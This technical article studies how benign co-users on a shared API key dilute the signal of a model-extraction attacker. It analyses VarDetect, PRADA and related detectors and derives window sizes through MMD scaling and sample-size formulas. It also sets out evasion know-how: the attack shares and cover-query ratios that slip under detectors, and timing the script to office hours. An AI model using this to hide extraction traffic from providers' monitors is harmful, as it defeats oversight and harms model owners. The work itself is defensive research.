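# Detecting a model-extraction attacker who shares an API account with benign users

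## Shared accounts and the detectors that watch them

Model extraction means training a copy of a machine-learning model on its answers to queries. It threatens companies that sell machine learning as a service (MLaaS), whose customers pay for predictions over the internet while the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, stay on the provider's servers. In the simplest form, which Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2021) describe in *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks*, the attacker chooses inputs x, collects the model's answers g(x), and trains a substitute on the pairs (x, g(x)). The substitute deprives the provider of fees, and the attacker can also study it to find inputs that fool the original.

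Model extraction is usually called distillation when the target is a language model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that laboratories routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Providers object when customers distil their models without permission.

Copying a model takes many queries, and their volume gives a provider something to look for, which a single query rarely does. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst. Anyone might send it once, and the pattern shows only when variations arrive tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow skill. Pal and colleagues add that an alarm for each odd query could overwhelm the provider's security team, and that honest customers sometimes send odd queries too.

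Published detectors tend to evaluate a stream of queries, usually grouped by account, the unit that the provider bills and can ban. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) describes flagging individual accounts as the long-standing defence. A per-account detector computes one suspicion score from all of an account's recent queries, which are called its window.

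VarDetect, Pal and colleagues' detector for image classifiers, keeps the latest 100 queries from each account. A neural network turns every image into a short list of numbers. The detector then computes the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how far apart two sets of samples are, between those 100 images and the model's training images. If the MMD exceeds a threshold, the detector alerts the security team.

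*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) describes an older detector that uses the distances between a customer's queries. These distances roughly follow a bell curve when the queries are natural. Many attacks generate artificial queries at controlled spacings, which distorts the curve.

### A key with ten users

Suppose a mapping firm pays for a model that names the traffic sign in a photograph. Its ten employees share one account and one API key, the secret string that ties a request to an account. Each employee sends 1,000 pictures a day. Nine send street photographs from their work. The tenth sends 200 work photographs and runs a script that submits 800 miscellaneous pictures from the web and saves the model's answers.

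An attacker can copy a traffic-sign model using pictures that have nothing to do with traffic signs. Pal and colleagues used 100,000 such queries to train a substitute for an undefended traffic-sign classifier, and the substitute was right on about 94% of test images. The tenth employee would send that many queries in about four months.

The attacker share, written ρ, is the fraction of an account's queries that belong to the attack. Here it is 800 out of 10,000, or 0.08. It counts queries, not people: if the script sent 9,200 pictures a day, ρ would rise to 0.5 with the same ten employees. (Pal and colleagues call this quantity the dilution factor, a slightly confusing name, since a higher factor means a less diluted attack.) Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, write the traffic as a mixture,

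$$T \sim (1-\rho)P_b + \rho P_a,$$

where T is the window, P_b the distribution of benign queries and P_a the distribution of attack queries. A window of n queries then holds ρn attack queries on average.

A detector's detection rate is the fraction of windows with an attacker that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the fraction of benign windows that it flags. A detector that flags 700 of 1,000 windows with an attacker and 10 of 1,000 benign ones has a detection rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. The usual aim, which Liu and colleagues state formally, is to set the highest tolerable false-alarm rate and maximize the detection rate within that limit.

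A detection rate is hard to interpret without the attacker's share of the account's queries, because an account full of attack queries is much easier to flag than one with a few. False-alarm rates are also not always comparable between papers. Juuti and colleagues count false alarms per chunk of 50 queries, while Khilar counts them per week of traffic.

Both rates also describe windows, each of which contains only some of an account's queries. At the mapping firm, a window of 100 queries would contain eight attack pictures on average. *D-ADD* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used windows of 16 queries in many of its tests. If the firm's queries arrived in random order, about a quarter of windows that size would contain no attack pictures. A detector would be correct to pass one of these windows even though an attacker was using the account.

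### How an account comes to be shared

Some teams share one API key for convenience. Every request then carries the same key, often from the same office network, so the provider has little beyond the queries and their times to tell colleagues apart. OpenAI forbids this practice in its *Best practices for API key safety*, which requires a unique key for each team member.

Separate keys within a shared account let the provider sort the account's traffic by project or by person, depending on how the keys are assigned. OpenAI's *Can I share my API key with my teammate/coworker?* advises creating keys for each project, which shows usage by project but may still leave several people using one key. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, creates a key for each person at sign-in, according to Anthropic's *Workspaces*.

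An application that serves its own customers shares its account by design. For example, a company might build a tutoring app on a language model and send thousands of pupils' questions to the provider under its own key. OpenAI tells developers never to put a key in a web page or mobile app, where strangers could take it, and to send all requests through their own server. This is sound security practice, but it hides the pupils further because the provider receives every request from the company's server. The company can probably tell its pupils apart by their logins, and it can attach an end-user identifier to each request. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends this identifier but does not require it.

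Resellers offer access to models they do not own. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) traces the demand to high prices and providers' regional limits, and adds that official terms prohibit the resale of keys. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), summarising an investigation by Matt Lenhard, describes resellers that pool keys from various sources and use software that can spread requests across the pool. He says the market seems to be mostly in China. Pooling mixes parts of many customers' traffic in one account and also scatters each customer's traffic over many accounts. The scattering is a separate problem, which Khilar studies. Juuti and colleagues conceded that an attacker with enough accounts could get around their detector. Anthropic reports a proxy network that mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests, so the two problems can occur together.

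The last route is theft, where a stranger uses the owner's quota through a leaked key and the queries of both fall in the same window. The bills can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026). TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* reports that thieves also use stolen access to set up proxy services, so one theft may put many users on the same key.

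The attacker's requests carry a valid key, though they may come from an unfamiliar network address. OpenAI lets account owners list permitted addresses and have requests from any other address rejected, even if the key is valid. This helps against a thief who uses the key from elsewhere, but not against a colleague in the same office.

These cases look alike in a window of queries, but the account holders differ in how able and willing they are to investigate. The mapping firm could question its staff, and the tutoring company could look up a login. A reseller may have strong reasons not to ask, and the owner of a stolen key may not know that anything is wrong.

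### One account, one individual

Much of the research assumes, without saying so, that only one person uses each account. Pal and colleagues state this assumption in their threat model, which defines a user as a single account used by one individual. The same assumption appears in tests of extraction detectors, which, according to Liu and colleagues, commonly involve benign users who send only legitimate queries and attackers who carry out a complete extraction.

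The assumption lets us treat a finding about an account as a finding about a person. That inference fails at the mapping firm, which causes several problems.

When ten people share an account, the score describes their combined queries rather than any one person's behaviour, so nine honest employees can make an attacker's queries look normal. Combining queries can also make honest users look suspicious. Juuti and colleagues expect a benign client's queries to have a natural and consistent distribution, and each of their simulated benign clients drew its pictures from one dataset. Ten people with different jobs might not produce such regular queries, even if all of them were honest.

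Once a detector flags a shared account, its response also harms the benign users. D-ADD, built by Mei and colleagues, keeps a sliding window of each account's queries and compares them, class by class, with the model's training data. When the resulting score passes the threshold, the system answers the account's current query with a random label instead of the model's answer. This is a sensible way to spoil the copy if the attacker is the account's only user. But if the mapping firm's score stayed above the threshold for a day, 9,200 of the 10,000 random labels would go to legitimate work, even though the detector was right about the account.

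VarDetect can also fail in a less obvious way, when it is retrained after false alarms. Pal and colleagues suggest that when the security team judges an alarm false, the provider may add that user's queries to the detector's training data to prevent similar alarms. If a reviewer looks at a handful of the firm's pictures, finds street photographs, and clears the account, the script's pictures also go into the training data as examples of normal use.

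Pal and colleagues were aware of the gap. They tested VarDetect against an attacker who adds cover queries, which are ordinary queries sent to make an account look normal, and they remark that the same test covers an account on which only some of the users are malicious. This is fair for the score, since the detector gets the same kind of mixture either way. But a lone attacker has to pay for cover queries, which Pal and colleagues count as a success for the defence, while the tenth employee gets cover free from nine colleagues. Banning the mapping firm would also stop those nine people's work, a harm that doesn't arise when the attacker is the account's only user.

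### Three decisions that need different evidence

A provider that suspects a shared account must decide whether an attacker is using it, which queries belong to the attack, and which person sent them.

A window score bears on the first. It requires a sample of normal traffic, enough recent queries from the account, and a threshold. Even here the evidence is indirect, because the score measures how unusual the queries are. Copying is only one reason for unusual queries. An employee testing the sign model on odd pictures before the firm relied on it could raise the score as the script does.

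Picking out the attack queries requires evidence about each query, and extraction is hardest to see at that level. Liu and colleagues' detector flags a whole window and does not attempt to label the queries inside it. In the example, a reviewer might be able to pick them out by eye, since most of the script's pictures contain no traffic sign. But if the tenth employee had collected answers to street photographs instead, no single picture would look out of place. An experiment on the reverse problem, where one attack is spread across many accounts, suggests that detecting an attack can be much easier than identifying everything that belongs to it. Khilar hid 50 cooperating accounts in real chat traffic. When the best-calibrated detector fired, nearly all the accounts it flagged were cooperating, but it flagged only 12% to 31% of the cooperating accounts.

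No analysis of the score can determine who sent the queries, because the detectors described above compute it from the queries alone. Changing who sent each query in a window would leave the score the same. A flagged window at the mapping firm is therefore equally consistent with one employee and a script, two employees who split the pictures between them, a thief with the firm's key, or a manager who has told the whole staff to help copy the model.

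Telling these stories apart requires information from outside the queries. Anthropic traced some accounts in a distillation campaign to specific researchers at the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek by examining request metadata, the technical details that accompany a request. The mapping firm's requests all carry one key and come from one office, so the metadata may not distinguish the ten employees, and the provider would need the firm's own records. Even if the provider identified the tenth employee, it would still have to separate the 200 legitimate pictures that employee sends each day from the other 800.

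## How benign users weaken the attacker's signal

A provider must first decide whether a shared account contains an attacker, which gets harder as the attacker share ρ falls. The mixture $(1-\rho)P_b + \rho P_a$ makes it possible to calculate how much harder. It treats every query in the window as an independent draw that is part of the attack with probability ρ and benign otherwise. Queries from a real office are not independent, but the calculation gives a baseline for judging more realistic cases.

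### Distance from normal traffic

MMD compares two distributions by searching for a function whose average differs between them. Take any function f that gives each query a number, such as the amount of sky in a photograph. Average it over the account's queries, average it over normal queries, and subtract. The MMD is the largest gap that any function in a chosen class F can produce, as Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues define it in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2012):

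$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q) = \sup_{f \in F}\left(\mathbb{E}_P[f] - \mathbb{E}_Q[f]\right).$$

The class of functions must be limited, because an unrestricted search would find large gaps between any two finite samples, even samples from the same source. Gretton and colleagues use smooth functions built from a kernel k(x, y), a formula for the similarity of two queries. This choice makes the search unnecessary, because the squared MMD equals the average similarity within the first set, plus the average similarity within the second, minus twice the average similarity between them.

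The effect of benign co-users follows directly from the definition. For any function f, the gap between the mixed traffic and normal traffic is

$$(1-\rho)\mathbb{E}_{P_b}[f] + \rho\,\mathbb{E}_{P_a}[f] - \mathbb{E}_{P_b}[f] = \rho\left(\mathbb{E}_{P_a}[f] - \mathbb{E}_{P_b}[f]\right).$$

Every gap shrinks by the factor ρ, so the largest gap does too:

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P_T,P_b) = \rho\,\mathrm{MMD}(P_a,P_b), \qquad \mathrm{MMD}^2(P_T,P_b) = \rho^2\,\mathrm{MMD}^2(P_a,P_b),$$

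where P_T is the distribution of the account's queries. At the mapping firm, where ρ is 0.08, the distance is 8% of what the script alone would produce, and the squared distance is 0.64%. The effect is not peculiar to MMD. *On the Robustness of Kernel Goodness-of-Fit Tests* (2024) proves the same proportionality for a related measure, the kernel Stein discrepancy.

Liu and colleagues' detector uses the squared distance, and VarDetect uses the plain distance. Squaring doesn't put a detector at a great disadvantage, because the random error in the squared score also shrinks faster as the window grows. Near zero, that error falls roughly as 1/n, compared with 1/√n for the plain distance. Gretton and colleagues show that the smallest distance their test can detect falls as 1/√n when both samples grow together. Since the attacker's distance is proportional to the attacker's share of queries, ρ,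 the window must grow as 1/ρ², so halving that share quadruples the number of queries the provider needs.

The related problem of fitting a model to data that contain a share ε of outliers gives a sense of scale. *Finite sample properties of parametric MMD estimation* (2019) gives an error bound of the order of 1/√n or ε, whichever is larger, so a share well below 1/√n is hidden by sampling error. For a window of 100 queries, 1/√n is 10%, and for 1,500 queries it is 2.6%. These are only orders of magnitude, but a 5% attack lies between them, and Liu and colleagues caught such attacks far more often with the longer window.

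The usual kernels also limit how far strange queries can move the distance. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026), a paper on making decisions with contaminated data, notes that a mixture with a contaminated fraction ρ always lies within an MMD of 2κρ of the clean distribution, where κ² is the highest similarity the kernel can give a query with itself. VarDetect adds up five Gaussian kernels, each of which gives identical inputs a similarity of 1, so κ² is 5. A 5% attack can therefore move the true distance by at most about 0.22, however unusual its pictures are. Pal and colleagues set the alarm threshold at 0.25 when they used VarDetect to block attackers. If an account's benign pictures matched the training images exactly, a 5% attack could cross that threshold only if sampling error raised the measured distance.

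### The window a provider needs

The effect can be calculated for a simpler detector that gives every query a suspicion score and averages the scores over the window. Suppose benign scores have mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and attack scores have the same standard deviation but mean δ > 0. The average over n queries then has mean 0 for a benign account and ρδ for an account with an attacker, with a random error of about σ/√n in both cases.

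The provider wants benign windows to exceed the threshold with probability α, so it sets the threshold at z_α σ/√n, where z_α is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α. To miss only a fraction β of windows with an attacker, the expected average ρδ must lie another z_β σ/√n above the threshold. Solving for n gives

$$n = \left(\frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)\,\sigma}{\rho\,\delta}\right)^2.$$

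This is the textbook sample-size formula with ρδ as the difference to be found. (Chalmers' *Calculation of sample sizes with normal distribution as a model* gives the two-sided version, which has α/2 in place of α.)

For a false-alarm rate of 1% and a detection rate of 90%, z_α is 2.326 and z_β is 1.282, and the square of their sum is about 13. The table below assumes that δ equals σ, which means a typical attack query looks more suspicious than about 84% of benign ones. The middle columns are calculated from the formula, and the last column shows what the same detector would achieve if it kept only 100 queries.

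| Attacker share ρ | Window for 90% detection | Attack queries in that window | Detection rate with 100 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 13 | 13 | nearly 100% |
| 50% | 52 | 26 | nearly 100% |
| 25% | 208 | 52 | 57% |
| 15% | 579 | 87 | 20% |
| 8% | 2,034 | 163 | 6% |
| 5% | 5,207 | 260 | 3% |
| 1% | about 130,000 | about 1,300 | 1% |

As the attacker's share ρ of the queries falls, the window grows as 1/ρ² and the number of attack queries in it grows as 1/ρ. Detection takes more attack queries because each one arrives with more benign queries, whose random variation hides it. An attacker with a 5% share can send 20 times as many attack queries before the expected alarm as one who has the account alone.

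At the mapping firm, the provider would need 2,034 queries to detect the attack, about a fifth of a day's traffic. By then the script would have submitted only 163 pictures, far fewer than the 100,000 that Pal and colleagues used for their 94% accurate copy. On these assumptions, nine honest coworkers would hardly delay detection.

An attack that resembles normal work takes more queries to detect. The share and the shift enter the formula only as the product ρδ, so a tenfold fall in δ has the same effect as a tenfold fall in ρ. If δ were a tenth of σ, the provider would need about 203,000 queries from the firm, or 20 days of traffic, and by then the script would have submitted about 16,000 pictures. An employee who used carefully chosen street photographs might be closer to this case than to the one in the table.

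The formula also shows how many attack queries an attacker can hide in an account of a given size. When δ equals σ, detection reaches 90% at about 3.6√n attack queries in a total of n, or about 360 among 10,000 queries and 3,600 among a million. An attacker can therefore hide more queries in a busier account, but they must make up a smaller share of its traffic.

Khilar derives a square-root law of the same kind for a more careful attacker, who sends only queries that real users might send but chooses more of them from a useful topic. Suppose benign users devote a fraction p of their queries to that topic anyway. Over n queries, a provider that knows which accounts to watch can expect to notice once the attacker's extra queries on the topic exceed roughly

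$$\sqrt{2n\,\ln(1/\alpha)\,p(1-p)}.$$

In Khilar's chat data, 1.48% of queries fell in the useful region. At that rate, ordinary users would send about 290 useful queries over twelve weeks of 1,640 queries each, and the attacker could add about 51 more. Knowing which accounts to watch is a demanding condition when an attack is spread across a whole service, but it is reasonable for a single shared account.

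Khilar also shows that a sequential test, which adds up evidence from week to week, eventually detects the attack if weekly scores are independent and attack traffic differs persistently from benign traffic. Imitating benign users delays detection. By the same reasoning, dilution delays detection without preventing it, as long as the provider keeps accumulating evidence and knows accurately what benign traffic looks like.

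Those two conditions matter a great deal because, at a 5% share, the attack in the table raises the average score by only 0.05σ. Ordinary variation among benign users could easily put an honest account's normal average 0.05σ above the provider's estimate. That account would then look just like one with an attacker, and a longer window wouldn't help.

The assumption that benign queries are independent is also doubtful, because people upload several frames of the same street or ask a string of questions about one essay. If benign queries came in runs of ten near-copies, their average would fluctuate roughly as much as the average of a tenth as many independent queries, so the provider would need a window about ten times as long. Random variation in the number of attack queries per window matters much less. At a 15% share, it would raise the required window from 579 queries to about 604.

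### Short windows

A detector may not be able to use as many queries as the formula requires. VarDetect, for instance, keeps 100. If the attacker sends 5% of the account's queries, a window of that size contains about five attack queries, which raise the average score in the worked example by half a standard error. The detector would flag only about 3.4% of such windows, compared with the 1% of benign windows it flags by mistake.

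Averaging queries over one long window works better than checking many short windows separately. Suppose the provider has 5,200 queries from an account and the attacker's share is 5%. Averaging them all in one window would give a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. If the provider instead divided them into 52 windows of 100 and investigated the account when any window raised an alarm, it would catch the attacker about 83% of the time, but it would also investigate about 41% of benign accounts. The long window does better because it adds up weak evidence that each short window would discard for being too weak to raise an alarm.

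With only 100 queries, the example detector reaches 90% detection when the attacker's share is at least 36%. To reach 90% at a 5% share, it would need a score that separates attack queries from benign ones by more than seven standard deviations. Attack queries would then be so easy to spot individually that averaging scores would add little.

### Looking for a few extreme queries

Averaging works best when many queries are slightly odd. When a few are very odd, the provider can do better by counting them.

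If the five attack queries in the same 100-query window score an average of 3σ above the benign mean, the window's average rises by 1.5 standard errors, and averaging catches the attacker only 20% of the time. A detector could instead raise an alarm when at least two queries score more than 3σ above the benign mean. If benign scores follow a bell curve, each benign query has a 0.135% chance of passing that threshold, so the detector flags about 0.8% of benign windows. Each attack query has a 50% chance, so the detector flags about 83% of windows that contain the attacker.

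If attack scores were only 1σ above the benign mean, the same counting rule would catch about 2.5% of these windows, slightly fewer than averaging would.

A provider won't usually know where to put the cutoff. Higher criticism (Donoho and Jin, 2004, *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*) tries many cutoffs and compares the number of significant results at each one with the number expected by chance. For example, 11 significant results in 250 tests at the 5% level is fewer than the 12.5 expected by chance.

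The method first turns each query's score into a p-value, the probability that a benign query would score at least as high. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and calculates

$$\mathrm{HC}^* = \max_{1 \le i \le \alpha_0 n} \frac{\sqrt{n}\,\left(i/n - p_{(i)}\right)}{\sqrt{p_{(i)}(1-p_{(i)})}},$$

where p_(i) is the i-th smallest p-value and α₀ sets how far down the list to look. At each cutoff, the formula compares the fraction of queries that are at least that extreme with the fraction expected by chance, measured in standard errors. If three queries in 100 have p-values of 0.00135, the term for the third of them is 7.8.

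Donoho and Jin study windows in which a fraction n^(−β) of the scores come from a shifted bell curve, with β between ½ and 1. There are then fewer than √n attack queries, too few to have a noticeable effect on a sum. The size of the shift, in standard deviations, is √(2r log n) with r below 1, so a typical attack score is also smaller than the largest benign scores. Whether anyone can detect the attack depends on whether r exceeds the boundary

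$$r^*(\beta) = \begin{cases} \beta - \tfrac{1}{2}, & \tfrac{1}{2} < \beta \le \tfrac{3}{4},\\[2pt] \left(1-\sqrt{1-\beta}\right)^2, & \tfrac{3}{4} < \beta < 1.\end{cases}$$

As n grows, every method fails below the boundary, but higher criticism succeeds above it without requiring the attacker's share or the size of the shift as inputs.

The boundary also shows that with at most about n^(1/4) attack queries, checking only the highest score works as well as higher criticism in the limit of large n. Between n^(1/4) and √n, higher criticism can detect attacks that the highest score misses. For a day of the mapping firm's traffic, that range is roughly 10 to 100 attack pictures. The tenth employee submits 800, well into the range where averaging works. Higher criticism would matter more for a patient attacker, or for one hidden in a much larger account.

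These results describe very large samples, so the windows may have to be enormous for them to apply. Donoho and Jin calculate the expected size of their signal for a case with √n attack queries among n observations and r = 0.05. With a million observations, this means 1,000 attack queries whose scores lie about 1.2 standard deviations above the benign mean. The expected signal is then 1.64, below the approximate alarm level of 2.29, and it remains below the alarm level even with ten billion observations.

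Short windows create a different problem because one highly unusual benign query can dominate the statistic. By Donoho and Jin's approximation, the smallest p-value alone would push HC* above 10 in about 1% of benign windows, so the 7.8 above would not justify an alarm at a 1% false-alarm rate. They suggest a variant that considers only p-values above 1/n, but in a window of 100 queries this rules out every cutoff below 0.01, including the one that worked well in the example.

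The provider must also know how often benign users send very odd queries. The counting rule assumed that 0.135% of benign queries are very odd. If the true rate were 1%, because the nine colleagues sometimes upload blurred or accidental photos, 26% of benign windows would contain two or more such queries. Because these queries are rare, estimating their rate takes much more benign data than estimating an average.

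It is uncertain whether extraction queries are extreme enough for any of this to work. Attackers often draw them from natural text or normal tasks, so Liu and colleagues look for a weak shift in the whole distribution, which favours averaging. Khilar tested higher criticism as a baseline on attacks spread over 50 accounts, and it caught almost none of them. This was a hard case for the method because no single account sent an unusual number of queries. Higher criticism would be more promising against the mapping firm's script, which sends pictures without any traffic signs.

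### Co-users and cover queries

The calculations so far apply equally to a lone attacker who sends cover queries, because MMD and an average score both ignore the order of queries in a window. Liu and colleagues therefore use one set of mixed windows to represent several kinds of diluted attack, including cover queries and slow extraction. Outside the window, real co-users differ from cover queries in several ways that affect both the attacker and the defender.

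The most obvious benefit to the attacker is that co-users provide cover for free. To keep attack queries to 5% of an account's traffic, a lone attacker must send 19 cover queries with each one, or 1.9 million for 100,000 attack queries. Pal and colleagues estimate that their detector makes an attacker send 4 to 6.67 times as many queries, which corresponds to attack shares of 25% and 15%. They also suggest that a provider can lower the alarm threshold to force the attacker to send more cover queries.

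Cover queries also use up an attacker's query budget. Khilar trained a small language model on the answers that different attacks would collect and tested it on school mathematics. Its score rose by 7.5, 10.4 and 15.9 percentage points with 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 mathematics prompts. When ordinary user prompts replaced half of each set, the gains fell by 48%, 27% and 24%, because the ordinary prompts taught the model nothing useful for the test. An attacker whose co-users already provide cover can use the whole budget for extraction.

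But the attacker can't add co-users at will. The mapping firm's employees send 9,200 benign pictures a day, including the tenth employee's own. To keep its share of the account's queries at 5%, the tenth employee's script could submit only about 484 pictures a day, and it would need about 207 days to collect 100,000 answers. A lone attacker can go as fast as the budget for cover queries and the provider's rate limits allow. A stricter detector would make the tenth employee's extraction slower rather than more expensive.

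Timing is also harder to control. Pal and colleagues' simulated attacker with a 10% share sends ten attack queries and then 90 benign ones, so every full window of 100 has the same mixture. Real employees go home, and if the script kept running overnight, a window of 100 might contain only its pictures, even though its share of the day's traffic was still only 8%. The detector in the table needs just 13 queries in that case. A window of 5,207 queries could miss the same burst, since 100 attack pictures would make up only 2% of it. This is a good reason to run a short window alongside a long one, with stricter thresholds because using two windows creates more chances of a false alarm. To stay hidden from both, the attacker would have to run the script only during office hours and slow it down whenever the colleagues slowed down, which is difficult without seeing the rest of the account's traffic.

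Blocking an attacker's account harms benign users only if they share it, but a shared account and a lone attacker's account may have the same score. The provider therefore needs other evidence of whether the account is shared before it decides how severely to respond.

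## Tests of per-account detectors on image classifiers

Researchers first measured how benign queries affect extraction detectors on small image classifiers, in papers published between 2018 and 2025. These models sort thumbnails of clothes, digits, animals or traffic signs into a fixed list of classes, a much simpler task than that of the language models attackers now copy. The experiments are still useful because they show how large the attacker's share of the queries had to be before a working detector raised an alarm. Most simulate a lone attacker who sends cover queries, so the benign traffic consists of pictures from a dataset.

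### How VarDetect scores an account

VarDetect (2021) converts each image into a short list of numbers, called its code, using the first of the two neural networks in a variational autoencoder. The second network reconstructs the image from the code. Pal and colleagues train both networks on the protected model's own training images and on copies of those images blended with random noise. A standard variational autoencoder encourages all codes to follow one bell curve. VarDetect uses two curves, centred on 0 for normal images and 5 for noisy ones, each with a standard deviation of 1, so training pushes the codes of the two kinds of image apart.

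The provider needs no examples of attack queries for this method, which helps because it can't know in advance what an attacker will send. But the method depends on the assumption that the encoder will place attack images nearer to the noisy images than to the normal ones. This assumption held for all three kinds of attack that Pal and colleagues plotted for a clothing classifier.

To save computation, VarDetect estimates the MMD from small samples. It draws 20 codes from the account's window of 100 queries and 20 from the training images, computes the distance between the two samples, repeats this 100 times and averages the results.

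These small samples make a diluted attack harder to detect. If five of the 100 queries in the window belong to an attack, a sample of 20 contains one of them on average, and about a third of the samples contain none. Two random samples of 20 normal images also differ by chance, so even an account with only benign queries scores above zero. Averaging 100 samples makes the score less variable but doesn't remove this offset, so an attack has to raise the score above it to be detected.

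### Attackers at 5%, 15% and 25%

Pal and colleagues mixed each of three attacks with benign traffic, so that the attack made up 5%, 15% or 25% of the account's traffic. The first attack sends random pixels, the second sends slightly altered pictures from the model's own classes, and the third sends unrelated photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection.

On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, VarDetect with a threshold of 0.25 caught all three attackers at 15% and none at 5%. The misses at 5% are unsurprising because, by the bound in the previous section, such an attack can move the true distance by at most about 0.22. On the other two datasets, one of house numbers and one of German traffic signs, VarDetect also caught the attackers at 15%, except for the one who sent unrelated photographs to the traffic-sign model, whom it caught only at 25%.

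That exception closely resembles the script at the mapping firm, whose share is only 8%. VarDetect would probably miss it.

It isn't clear which threshold produced these results. The main text of the paper gives 0.25, but the appendix gives 0.5 for what appears to be the same experiment. The paper also gives identical figures for copies trained before VarDetect blocked the attacker under a threshold of 0.25 in the main text and 0.5 in an appendix table. With the altered clothing pictures, for example, the copy was right on 75.5% of test images, compared with 84.7% when nothing protected the model.

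Pal and colleagues tested two kinds of honest users, those whose pictures belong to the model's own classes and those whose pictures belong to similar classes absent from its training data, such as other traffic signs. The table shows which accounts set off an alarm when each carried only one kind of query. Users with pictures from the model's own classes never set off an alarm at these thresholds.

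| Threshold | Clothing | House numbers | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | All three attackers, and honest users with unfamiliar classes | All three attackers | All three attackers, and honest users with unfamiliar classes |
| 0.50 | All three attackers | All three attackers | All three attackers |
| 1.00 | All three attackers | Random pixels and altered pictures | Random pixels and altered pictures |
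| 1.50 | All three attackers | Random pixels only | Random pixels only |
| 2.50 | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |

When the attacker has the account alone, a threshold of 0.5 catches every attack and raises no alarms about honest users. Dilution shrinks the distance, so the provider may need a lower threshold. If catching a 15% attacker takes 0.25, the provider must also accept alarms about honest users with unfamiliar classes on two of the three datasets. If the appendix is right that 0.5 is enough, the provider avoids those alarms at 15%, but catching the 5% attacker on the clothing model still requires a threshold below 0.25.

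A distance of 0.25 may not mean quite the same thing in the two experiments, so combining their results requires caution. For the table, Pal and colleagues trained the models on half the classes to keep the other half unfamiliar, whereas the dilution test used all the classes. The table also shows only whether an alarm occurred, so a provider can't use it to estimate how often honest users would trigger one.

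### Co-users drawn from a test set

The benign queries in the dilution test came from the same source as the model's training images. This is close to the best case for the detector, because these queries add almost nothing to the distance except sampling error.

Nine honest employees who share an account with a tenth might send very different pictures. One might photograph signs at night, another might work abroad, and a third might upload scans of old survey photographs. Suppose their pictures alone gave the account a score of 0.3. A threshold of 0.25 would then flag the account whether or not the tenth employee was running an extraction script, so the alarm would not be evidence of an attack. The provider could raise the threshold to 0.5, but the script would then have to add much more to the score before the detector flagged the account. Pal and colleagues did not test an account that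 several different honest people share, with or without an attacker, so their experiment can't show how common this situation would be.

The attacks may also have been unusually easy to recognize. In *HODA*, Sadeghzadeh, Sobhanian and colleagues (2021) retested VarDetect on a model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes. Their attackers used Knockoff Nets, a method that sends the model natural photographs from another dataset and trains a copy on its answers. The attackers' accounts carried no benign traffic, but with windows of 100 queries, VarDetect caught fewer than 1% of the attackers who sent photographs from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with different classes, and about 17% of those who sent photographs from TinyImageNet. With 500 queries, the detection rates rose to 74% and 100%, respectively.

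The retest set the threshold at the largest distance that Sadeghzadeh and colleagues found in their sample of benign windows. This strict threshold kept false alarms at about 0.15%. A looser one would have caught more attacks, but VarDetect is unlikely to detect an attack at 15% of the traffic if it usually misses that attack at 100%.

### Distances between an account's own queries

VarDetect compares an account with the training data. PRADA, the 2018 detector, instead compares the account's queries with one another. For each new picture, it finds the nearest earlier picture that the model put in the same class, and records the distance. (To save memory, it keeps only some of the earlier pictures.) Once it has more than 100 distances, it discards any that lie over three standard deviations from the average and applies the Shapiro–Wilk test, which measures how well a set of numbers fits a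 bell curve:

$$W = \frac{\left(\sum_i a_i x_{(i)}\right)^2}{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}.$$

Here x_(i) is the i-th smallest distance, x̄ is the average distance, and the constants a_i come from the values expected from a bell curve. W lies between 0 and 1, and a value near 1 indicates that the distances fit a bell curve well. PRADA raises an alarm when W falls below a threshold.

PRADA works well against attackers who alter a few original images in steps of a fixed size. Juuti and colleagues tested it on a model that classifies handwritten digits, using two such attackers that began with 100 real digits and then switched to altered ones. PRADA detected them 20 to 40 queries after the switch.

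Natural photographs from an unrelated dataset have no such regular spacing. Mei and colleagues plotted a histogram of PRADA's distances for an attacker who sends CIFAR-100 photographs to a CIFAR-10 model, and it looked much like a benign user's. Replacing 10%, 20% or 30% of the attacker's photographs with CIFAR-10 images barely changed its shape.

PRADA could hardly detect this attack even without any benign pictures, so the result doesn't show that a little benign traffic hides an attacker from it. The attack still made up 70% to 90% of the queries in those mixtures. In a separate test on unmixed accounts, Mei and colleagues found that PRADA rated a random attack window as more suspicious than a random benign one 42% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. In a retest by Sadeghzadeh and colleagues with 500 queries, PRADA caught over 94% of attackers who altered pictures, but under 5%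 of those who sent natural photographs. PRADA would probably miss the script at the mapping firm even if the tenth employee were the only one using the key.

For attacks that PRADA can detect, Juuti and colleagues estimated how many dummy queries an attacker would need to evade it. They assumed the attacker had full knowledge of the detector, including its threshold, and added dummy distances until the whole set fitted a normal distribution. Depending on the attack and the model, this took 3 to 10 dummy queries for each real one, so real attack queries made up 9% to 25% of the total.

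These figures are for dummy queries that fill exactly the gaps in the attacker's histogram. Juuti and colleagues worked only with the distances, and found it difficult to make pictures that would produce them. Neither random noise nor natural pictures with added noise fooled PRADA. Benign users who upload whatever their work requires wouldn't fill the gaps on purpose either. An attacker who alters pictures might therefore still be detectable when they send less than 9% of a shared account's queries, though nobody appears to have tested this.

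Benign users can also produce query distances that don't fit a bell curve. Juuti and colleagues simulated a car that sends 30 pictures of each road sign as it approaches. Pictures of the same sign are much closer to each other than to pictures of other signs, so the distances are irregular. The detector missed one attack on the traffic-sign model at the lower thresholds, and the threshold that caught it produced many false alarms on these sequences. A mapping firm's street photographs could easily produce similar distances.

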